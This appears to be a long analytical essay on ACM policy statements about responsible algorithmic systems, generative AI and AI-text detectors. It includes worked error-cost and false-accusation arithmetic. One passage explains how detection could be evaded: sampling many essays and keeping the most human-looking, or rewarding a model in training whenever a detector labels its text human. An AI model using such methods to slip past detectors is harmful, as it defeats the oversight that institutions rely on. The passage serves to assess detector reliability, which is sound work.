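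The argument is stronger on responsibility than on trust. People reasonably trust aircraft and medicines that sometimes fail, because they have evidence of how often. If "trustworthy" means that a system has earned trust through this kind of evidence, the word describes what is asked for in the footnote. The practical benefit of the change is that the word "responsible" makes people ask who is responsible.

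### Legitimacy, competence and faces

Baeza-Yates cares most about the first of the nine principles. At a 2024 conference for programmers, he called it "my principle" (PyCon DE, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*). His Spanish essay explains part of its origin. He had grouped 30 properties of software and data under six headings, one of which included ethical, legal and scientific validity. An April 2022 draft of this grouping was one of the inputs to the nine principles, especially the first.

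He reasons that the other principles concern how to build and run a system well, which is no help if nobody should build it. He would therefore begin any audit by asking whether the system is legitimate, and would refuse to audit one that isn't, because the audit would make it look respectable. In the talk he broke legitimacy and competence into several questions: whether the benefits clearly exceed the dangers, whether the system rests on science, whether its builders have authority to solve the problem, and whether they have the right experts. On authority, he cited a French court's rejection of surveillance cameras at two high schools. He said the people who chose the cameras had no power to do so, valid consent was impossible, and the measure was out of proportion to the problem.

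His main example of missing science is software that infers personality from faces. A footnote in the statement mentions such projects and concludes that they "should not be deployed". Baeza-Yates regards them as a revival of physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character. He told the programmers about a researcher who had predicted political orientation from photographs with about 70% accuracy, and suggested that the software might be picking up cues such as beards and earrings. Such a correlation can beat chance without showing that faces reveal character. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that high scores on performance metrics make discredited theories look legitimate again. The practice has continued since the statement, including in a project that Doctorow (2025) drew attention to in *Business school professors trained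 an AI to judge workers' personalities based on their faces*.

Baeza-Yates sometimes goes further and asks why data about other people should be used to predict anyone's behaviour. A bank that refuses credit to young graduates because young people are riskier on average will be wrong about many of them. But this objection would also rule out a lot of useful screening, including his own. He helped develop a game that screens for dyslexia using data from other players. It was 81% accurate with 4,000 people in Spanish and 90% accurate with 1,500 in English. He uses the odd result that less data gave better accuracy to show why a team needs language experts, who would expect it because Spanish is spelled much as it sounds. The better distinction between the bank and the game is probably that the game measures something related to dyslexia, and that a false alarm leads only to a visit to a specialist.

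### Why the most accurate setting is rarely the best

In its advice on trade-offs, the statement claims that the best setup for a system is "rarely the one with maximum accuracy". Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, so it counts all errors equally. In the invented example below, a system examines 1,000 cases, of which 50 are positive, and its operator can choose between two settings. The last column shows the result of flagging nobody.

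| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 410 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 20 and a miss 1 | 220 | 1,205 | 50 |

If the system screens for a serious illness, a miss may well do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. B is then much better than A, although it is less accurate than flagging nobody. If a false alarm means imprisoning an innocent person, the ratio is reversed and A is better than B, but with these numbers, not using the system would do even less harm. The most accurate option is therefore not the best in either case.

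The general rule is short. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the case costs pM on average and flagging it costs (1 − p)F, so the operator should flag it when

p > F / (F + M)

When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which also maximises accuracy if the probabilities are reliable. The threshold falls to about 5% when a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and rises to about 95% when the reverse is true. "Rarely" is therefore a claim about how often the two errors are about equally harmful. The authors offered examples from health care and criminal justice but no survey. The claim seems safe for systems that make important decisions about people.

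In his talk, Baeza-Yates quoted three eighteenth-century answers to how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent: one for Voltaire, ten for the English judge William Blackstone and a hundred for Benjamin Franklin. The statement leaves such trade-offs to the professionals who apply the principles, in consultation with stakeholders, which gives engineers a lot of moral discretion.

### Baeza-Yates's views in 2026

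Baeza-Yates has since applied the point about errors in his research. In *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, presented at a summer school in Vienna in July 2026, Baeza-Yates (2026) described a training method that penalises medically dangerous mistakes more heavily. Compared with leading alternatives, it reduced critical errors by 20.0% to 92.4% on four sets of medical images. He also warned that an average can hide where a system fails. If there are two easy cases for every hard one, a model with 83% accuracy might be right on every easy case but only half the hard ones.

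In the same slides, he repeats his objection to the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk categories that he says "do not exist". He argues that risk is a continuous variable and that companies that assess themselves will choose the lowest category they can. He had told Zicari the same in February 2022, eight months before he co-led a statement recommending impact tiers. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because it is easier to judge how a decision affects someone than how likely a system is to fail. But tiers are still categories, and companies would have the same reason to choose a low one. At least in 2022, he preferred something like the US system for approving medicines, with three phases of trials for any system that might harm people, but the committees did not adopt this.

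Baeza-Yates and the committees agree on the scope of regulation. He thinks a law limited to AI leaves a loophole. His example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare records with averaged income data and issued 470,000 wrong debts between 2016 and 2020. The joint statement avoids the loophole by covering algorithmic systems whether or not they use AI.

Baeza-Yates's recent comments in the press are more about economics. In a September 2026 interview with the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, republished by GDA as *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*, he said that AI had widened both economic inequality and the digital divide, because half the world's people cannot use generative AI without internet access or a widely spoken language. He also worried that the entry-level jobs in which people gain experience are disappearing. He thought only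 coordinated global action could lead to a fairer outcome, and agreed with Bill Gates that it does not yet exist. None of these points appear in the 2022 statement, which contains little about jobs or the distribution of wealth.

### Principles without enforcement

Critics had doubted the value of such documents well before 2022. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of AI guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in practice. His answer was "No, most often not", chiefly because nobody enforces them. He added that companies use voluntary guidelines to persuade legislators that laws are unnecessary. His evidence included an experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical decisions about software. They found no significant difference between those who had seen the ACM's Code of Ethics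 and those who had not.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) explained the problem by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors have duties to their patients, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and sanctions for misconduct, while AI developers have little of this. He also argued that agreement on words like "fairness" conceals disagreement about what they require.

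One of these criticisms, that such principles support self-regulation, does not apply to the 2022 statement, which says that market forces are unlikely to make companies balance risks to society against their own interests, and that public policy is therefore necessary. Some of the duties it sets out are also specific enough to check, such as keeping a log of errors. Baeza-Yates has made the principles a little more practical by assigning them to stages of a system's life, with an impact assessment at the start and an audit when something fails.

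Mittelstadt's complaint about vague terms still applies to much of the statement. For example, it says builders need to be "widely regarded as socially legitimate" by the people their system affects, but does not explain how to establish this. The statement recognises the need for enforcement but proposes no regulator or penalty. It leaves liability to law and public policy, and describes the nine principles as "inspirational". Its effect therefore depends largely on whether legislators take up its request for mandatory audit trails.

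Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to guidelines than Hagendorff's assessment. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that awareness had grown and firms were adopting guidelines and toolkits more widely, but staff often lacked the training and organisational support to use them. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence that companies have adopted guidelines than that the guidelines changed what they built.

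## Garfinkel, Matthews and the statements on generative AI since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the nine principles came out. The US and European committees responded on 27 June 2023 with a second joint statement, *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies*. Its lead authors for the US committee were Ravi Jain (who chaired the global council's working group on generative AI), Matthews and Alejandro Saucedo. The credits list Garfinkel, Hendler and Kisselburgh for important contributions and Baeza-Yates for assistance, but do not include Spafford.

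In the introduction, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* reproduces, the committees wrote that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm would probably not be enough. They also expected to revise their principles as the technology changed.

The committees' statement on generative AI contains thirteen principles. It opens with four written for generative AI, followed by nine from 2022, of which four were adapted and five reaffirmed unchanged. BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) and the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, both give the total as eight, which leaves out the five unchanged principles. BigDATAwire also puts the adapted principles before the new ones.

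| Principle | Origin | What the committees ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment and use | New | Legal limits where needed to minimise harm; strict conditions for high-risk systems |
| Ownership | New | Intellectual property law that takes account of how generative AI works |
| Personal data control | New | A way for people to keep their data out of training and out of what a system generates |
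| Correctability | New | Public repositories where people can record a system's errors and perhaps correct them |
| Transparency | Adapted | Conspicuous notice that a product uses generative AI |
| Auditability and contestability | Adapted | Records of models, algorithms, data and outputs, where possible |
| Limiting environmental impact | Adapted | Agreed methods for measuring and reducing the impact |
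| Heightened security and privacy | Adapted | Protection against new kinds of attack and data leak |

### The four new principles

The limits on use are the most demanding part of the statement. A high-risk system would need adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop", and a clear consensus among the relevant stakeholders that its benefits will substantially outweigh its harms. Read literally, the consensus requirement would let almost any affected group block a system by objecting. The committees probably meant something looser, but they did not say who counts as a stakeholder or how much disagreement is acceptable.

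The 2023 wording on keeping a human in the loop is also hard to reconcile with Matthews's own 2020 warning about badly defined roles for people. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day would satisfy that wording without adding much protection.

On ownership, the committees mostly identified a problem. Jain told BigDATAwire that it was unclear who owns something an AI system has made and who is liable for it. He listed as candidates the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the service built on it, and the creator of the material from which the output derives. He wanted the law to settle this "pretty quickly".

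Matthews explained control over personal data with the analogy of a house cleaner, who needs access to your private rooms. If you found out that the cleaner was photographing your closets and papers for some other purpose, you would tell the cleaner to leave. The analogy fits a person who types private details into a chatbot, but it fits less well when a company has collected text that people posted openly on the web. Those people never let the company in or agreed to its terms, and they may not know there is anything to opt out of.

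An opt-out is also much easier to honour before training than after it. Deleting a document from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and five months later the US committee listed "unlearning" among the problems researchers still had to solve. Correctability has the same problem. A public repository of errors would warn other users and give developers something to work from, but recording an error doesn't stop the model from repeating it. The principle does improve on the error log in the 2022 statement in one way, by letting outsiders see the record and add to it.

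### Regulating the highest risks

In her interview with BigDATAwire, Matthews argued for regulation that would "laser-focus" on the systems where the consequences are most severe and most probable. In her view, these should face mandatory risk management, and the rest could develop with little interference. She compared the approach to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and described the American situation as "the Wild West". The ACM had not joined the calls for a pause in AI research.

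This is close to the impact tiers of 2022, but generative AI makes them harder to apply. A hiring program has one use and so fits one tier, but the same chatbot can write a poem, summarise a contract and advise a patient. Matthews proposed classifying the use rather than the model, and requiring the companies that release these tools to say which uses are safe. That seems right but incomplete, because a company can declare a use unsafe in its terms of service and still profit from it. A rule of this kind would also need to cover what the company does to prevent that use.

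Matthews said that the ACM had been working with the office of Senator Chuck Schumer, and that Schumer expected federal regulation within months. Congress did not pass a general AI law in that time.

Hendler, then chair of the global council, was less specific about what the law should require. He called for scientists, policymakers and industry leaders to work together in the public interest to understand the limits and risks of generative AI as well as its benefits, and offered the ACM as a place to build consensus.

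Matthews's main example of a bad use of chatbots was searching for information. A chatbot "is not a tool that should be used primarily for information discovery", she said, because it makes things up. She thought it was fine for people who know a subject to use one to write smooth prose, since they can catch its mistakes, but she saw danger in relying on one for answers the user cannot check.

This description of the technology is now dated. Chatbots in mid-2023 answered mostly from what they had learned in training. Current ones routinely search the web and link to what they find, and they are far more accurate on questions with a definite answer. People now commonly use them to look things up. Her test of whether the user can check the answer has lasted better, because it does not depend on a particular error rate. Someone who gets one wrong answer in fifty is better off than someone who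 gets one in five, but is also less likely to look for errors, and links help only the people who follow them.

### The statement on detectors

Garfinkel was the lead author of the US committee's next text on the subject, a statement on systems said to detect AI-generated content. Medsker dates it to 6 October 2023, and the ACM publicised it on 18 October. Of the six, only Baeza-Yates was among the eleven other main contributors.

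Schools wanted to know whether students had written their own essays, employers wanted the same for job applications, and media companies wanted to tell human comments from automated ones. According to ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023), the committee concluded that no available detector was reliable enough to be the sole basis for decisions that could alter someone's life or career. It made six recommendations:

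- Systems that automatically flag images and other media for rejection are acceptable only if the risk of a false rejection is exceedingly low and people can appeal to a human.
- Institutions should generally not reject text automatically when the stakes are high, even if they allow appeals. The examples are classroom assignments and applications for university places, credit or jobs.
- Institutions that use detectors should have codes of conduct or similar rules that require people to follow their AI policies.
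- Anyone who suffers an adverse decision based even partly on an AI system's output should be able to contest it.
- People who evaluate content should receive continuing training in how to validate it.
- Governments and companies should spend more on research into detection and its effects.

The stricter treatment of text is the most useful feature of the list, because an appeal is a weak remedy for a student, who would have to prove they didn't use AI, often with only old drafts as evidence. The recommendation on training is less satisfactory because, if no method is reliable, it's hard to see what evaluators should learn except to give the software little weight.

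In a draft that ACM SIGAI published, the committee said that detectors could provide "useful preliminary assessments" but that nobody should accept their outputs as proof. In the press release, Garfinkel described the statement as a technical contribution to a "moral panic" and encouraged all institutions to hold off on deploying systems that automatically detect and discard AI-generated material. His advice went a little further than the first recommendation, which would permit such a system for images if it met the two conditions.

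### How many accusations are false

A detector of AI-written text can seem accurate and still flag the work of many innocent people. In a hypothetical example, a university uses a detector to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. The detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
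| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The university makes 108 accusations, and 18 of them, or one in six, are false. The share is this high, even though the detector is wrong about only one human essay in fifty, because there are nine times as many human essays as AI-written ones.

In general, let p be the share of essays that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human essays it wrongly flags. Then

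share of accusations that are false = (1 − p)f / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, slightly more than half of the accusations would be false, compared with about 2% if it wrote 500. The same detector's accusations are therefore much less reliable in a class where few students cheat, and a teacher can't know whether a class is like that without already knowing who cheated. To reduce the share of false accusations to 1% in the original example, the university would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one in a thousand human-written essays.

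The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who honestly writes 40 essays would have a 55% chance of at least one false accusation at a 2% error rate, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a student whose style resembles a chatbot's is likely to be wrongly flagged repeatedly. That would concentrate the false accusations on fewer students, who would each face more of them.

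### Can anyone build a reliable detector?

More fundamentally, Garfinkel argued that detection is an open-ended problem, because people can use a detector that works today to build a generator that evades it. Someone could produce ten versions of an essay, run each through the detector and keep the one that looks most human. A developer could automate this by rewarding a model during training whenever the detector classifies its text as human-written, and a better detector would be more useful for this training.

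The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a permanent solution is possible, but weaker reason to think that detectors fail in ordinary use, because it assumes someone who has access to the detector and is trying to beat it. Many students who paste in a chatbot's answer make little effort to avoid detection. The argument also concerns AI text that escapes detection, whereas most of the committee's recommendations are meant to protect people from false accusations, and a detector that is easy to evade could still almost never accuse anyone wrongly.

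Knott (2023), writing with Baeza-Yates and others, argued that companies should have to provide a reliable way of detecting a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. That same year, Baeza-Yates also helped with the committee's statement, which called existing detectors unreliable. The two positions are compatible because the committee was warning institutions about tools sold by third parties, and a model's developer can do things that a third party can't.

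In a paper on AI policy, GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, compares the main ways to identify AI-generated text. A developer can build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, into its model. GPTZero rates this as reliable, with almost no false positives, but notes that it does not cover open-source models or paraphrased text, and that developers have little incentive to add a watermark that may make their models worse. A developer can instead log everything its model produces and compare suspect text with the log. This gives high certainty but intrudes on users' privacy, costs a lot to maintain and is difficult to enforce across every tool. These weaknesses are real, though GPTZero has a commercial reason to point them out in alternatives to its own product.

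Watermarks address the committee's main concern better than Garfinkel's. They fail mostly by missing AI text, so a school that relied on them would miss some cheating but accuse few innocent students. That comes much closer to the "exceedingly low" risk of false rejection in the first recommendation. A determined student could still avoid detection by paraphrasing the text or using a model without a watermark.

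Provenance tracking, another technique NIST has reviewed, attaches a record of origin to a file such as a photograph. An honest creator can then show where the file came from, and nobody has to infer it from the pixels. But a missing record proves little, because most genuine files don't have one.

Legislators have taken up the idea of making developers responsible. The US Senate's *AI Labeling Act 2026*, a bill from June 2026, would require providers of generative AI to offer a tool for detecting their systems' output, with clear instructions, and to help online platforms meet their own obligations. It exempts content that a provider uses only for internal research. Such a law should make false accusations rarer if the tools rely on watermarks or logs. But open access to a detection tool would also let the evader Garfinkel describes keep rewording a text until the tool no longer detects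 it.

### Advice to the agencies

Between July and December 2023 the US committee also sent comments on AI to several parts of the federal government. Medsker lists them without naming authors:

| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | White House science office | National AI priorities |
| 7 August | Food and Drug Administration | AI in developing drugs and biological products |
| 15 October | Federal Election Commission | A petition to clarify the law on fraudulent misrepresentation |
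| 24 October | Departments of State and Commerce | The G7's Hiroshima principles on AI |
| 29 November | Copyright Office | AI and copyright |
| 5 December | Office of Management and Budget | Federal agencies' own use of AI |

The committee's position could shift with the subject. In ACM's *Response to US Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023), it shared some of the concerns of authors and publishers about large language models but was more worried that new rules might harm academic research. If the law required permission for every copyrighted work used in training, a company with a commercial chatbot could treat this as a cost of doing business, but funding agencies would be unlikely to pay for a university to contact every copyright owner. Academic researchers would then have to use unrepresentative data or abandon their projects, including those on detecting deepfakes and preventing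 chatbots from making things up.

The committee blamed loose definitions and gave examples of rules that would cover too much or too little. Trials of new drugs need the informed consent of their subjects, but a broad enough definition of "research on human subjects" would also cover asking a few friends to try some software. An exception can also be too broad. When Congress was writing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts tools for breaking copy protection, some parties wanted a blanket exemption for encryption research. Congress saw that this would let anyone distribute such a tool by attaching it to a self-published "research paper", so it listed the permitted acts instead.

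Lee Hollaar, a committee member, had told the Copyright Office in separate comments that special requirements for AI make little sense without "a precise definition", and the committee quoted him with approval. In March 2022, with Matthews as lead author, the committee had asked the White House to define AI as broadly as possible. The two positions can reasonably be reconciled, since a broad definition keeps a company from escaping responsibility for decisions about people by calling its software something else, while a rule about chatbots needs a narrow one to avoid covering a laboratory that designs circuits. The committee did not offer this explanation, so a legislator who read both documents could reasonably be unsure which definition it wanted.

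The committee also had more of a stake in this issue than in most it advises on. It acknowledged that many ACM members are academics who do this kind of research and publish it in ACM journals. Its argument may still be right, but the committee was arguing on behalf of ACM's own members while presenting its comments as unbiased technical advice.

The effect of the other comments is hard to trace. OMB had issued a draft memorandum on how agencies should govern their use of AI, along with eight questions for the public. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), it received 208 submissions before it issued the final version in March 2024. The committee sent one of them, on the last day of the comment period.

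The Federal Election Commission voted in September 2024 not to begin writing a new rule on AI in campaign advertisements, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Instead, it adopted an interpretation of its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation, which among other things forbid a candidate to pose as an opponent in a damaging way.

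### Since 2025

In 2023, the White House science office asked for help with a national strategy to use AI's benefits and manage its risks. In February 2025, it requested comments on an AI Action Plan, this time asking how to sustain American dominance in AI and avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. NITRD lists 10,068 submissions in response, nearly fifty times as many as the budget office had received. Matthews's case for mandatory risk management would have met a less receptive government and competed with far more submissions for attention.

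The ACM's European committee has been more visible than its US committee. ACM (2025) reported in its summer newsletter for members that the European committee had advised the European Commission on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, on climate disclosures under the AI Act and on data centres. It said the code included several of the committee's recommendations. The newsletter's policy news contained nothing from the US committee.

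Garfinkel has meanwhile moved to working with the global council. He chaired the committee responsible for TechBriefs when the council released one in 2026 on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text or images.

Agents make the question of liability that Jain raised in 2023 more pressing. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can buy the wrong goods or delete the wrong files before anyone has read its output. The developer of the model, the company that built the agent and the user who gave the instruction can then each blame another. The accountability principle of 2017 would hold an institution responsible for decisions made with its software, but it does not divide responsibility among these three parties.
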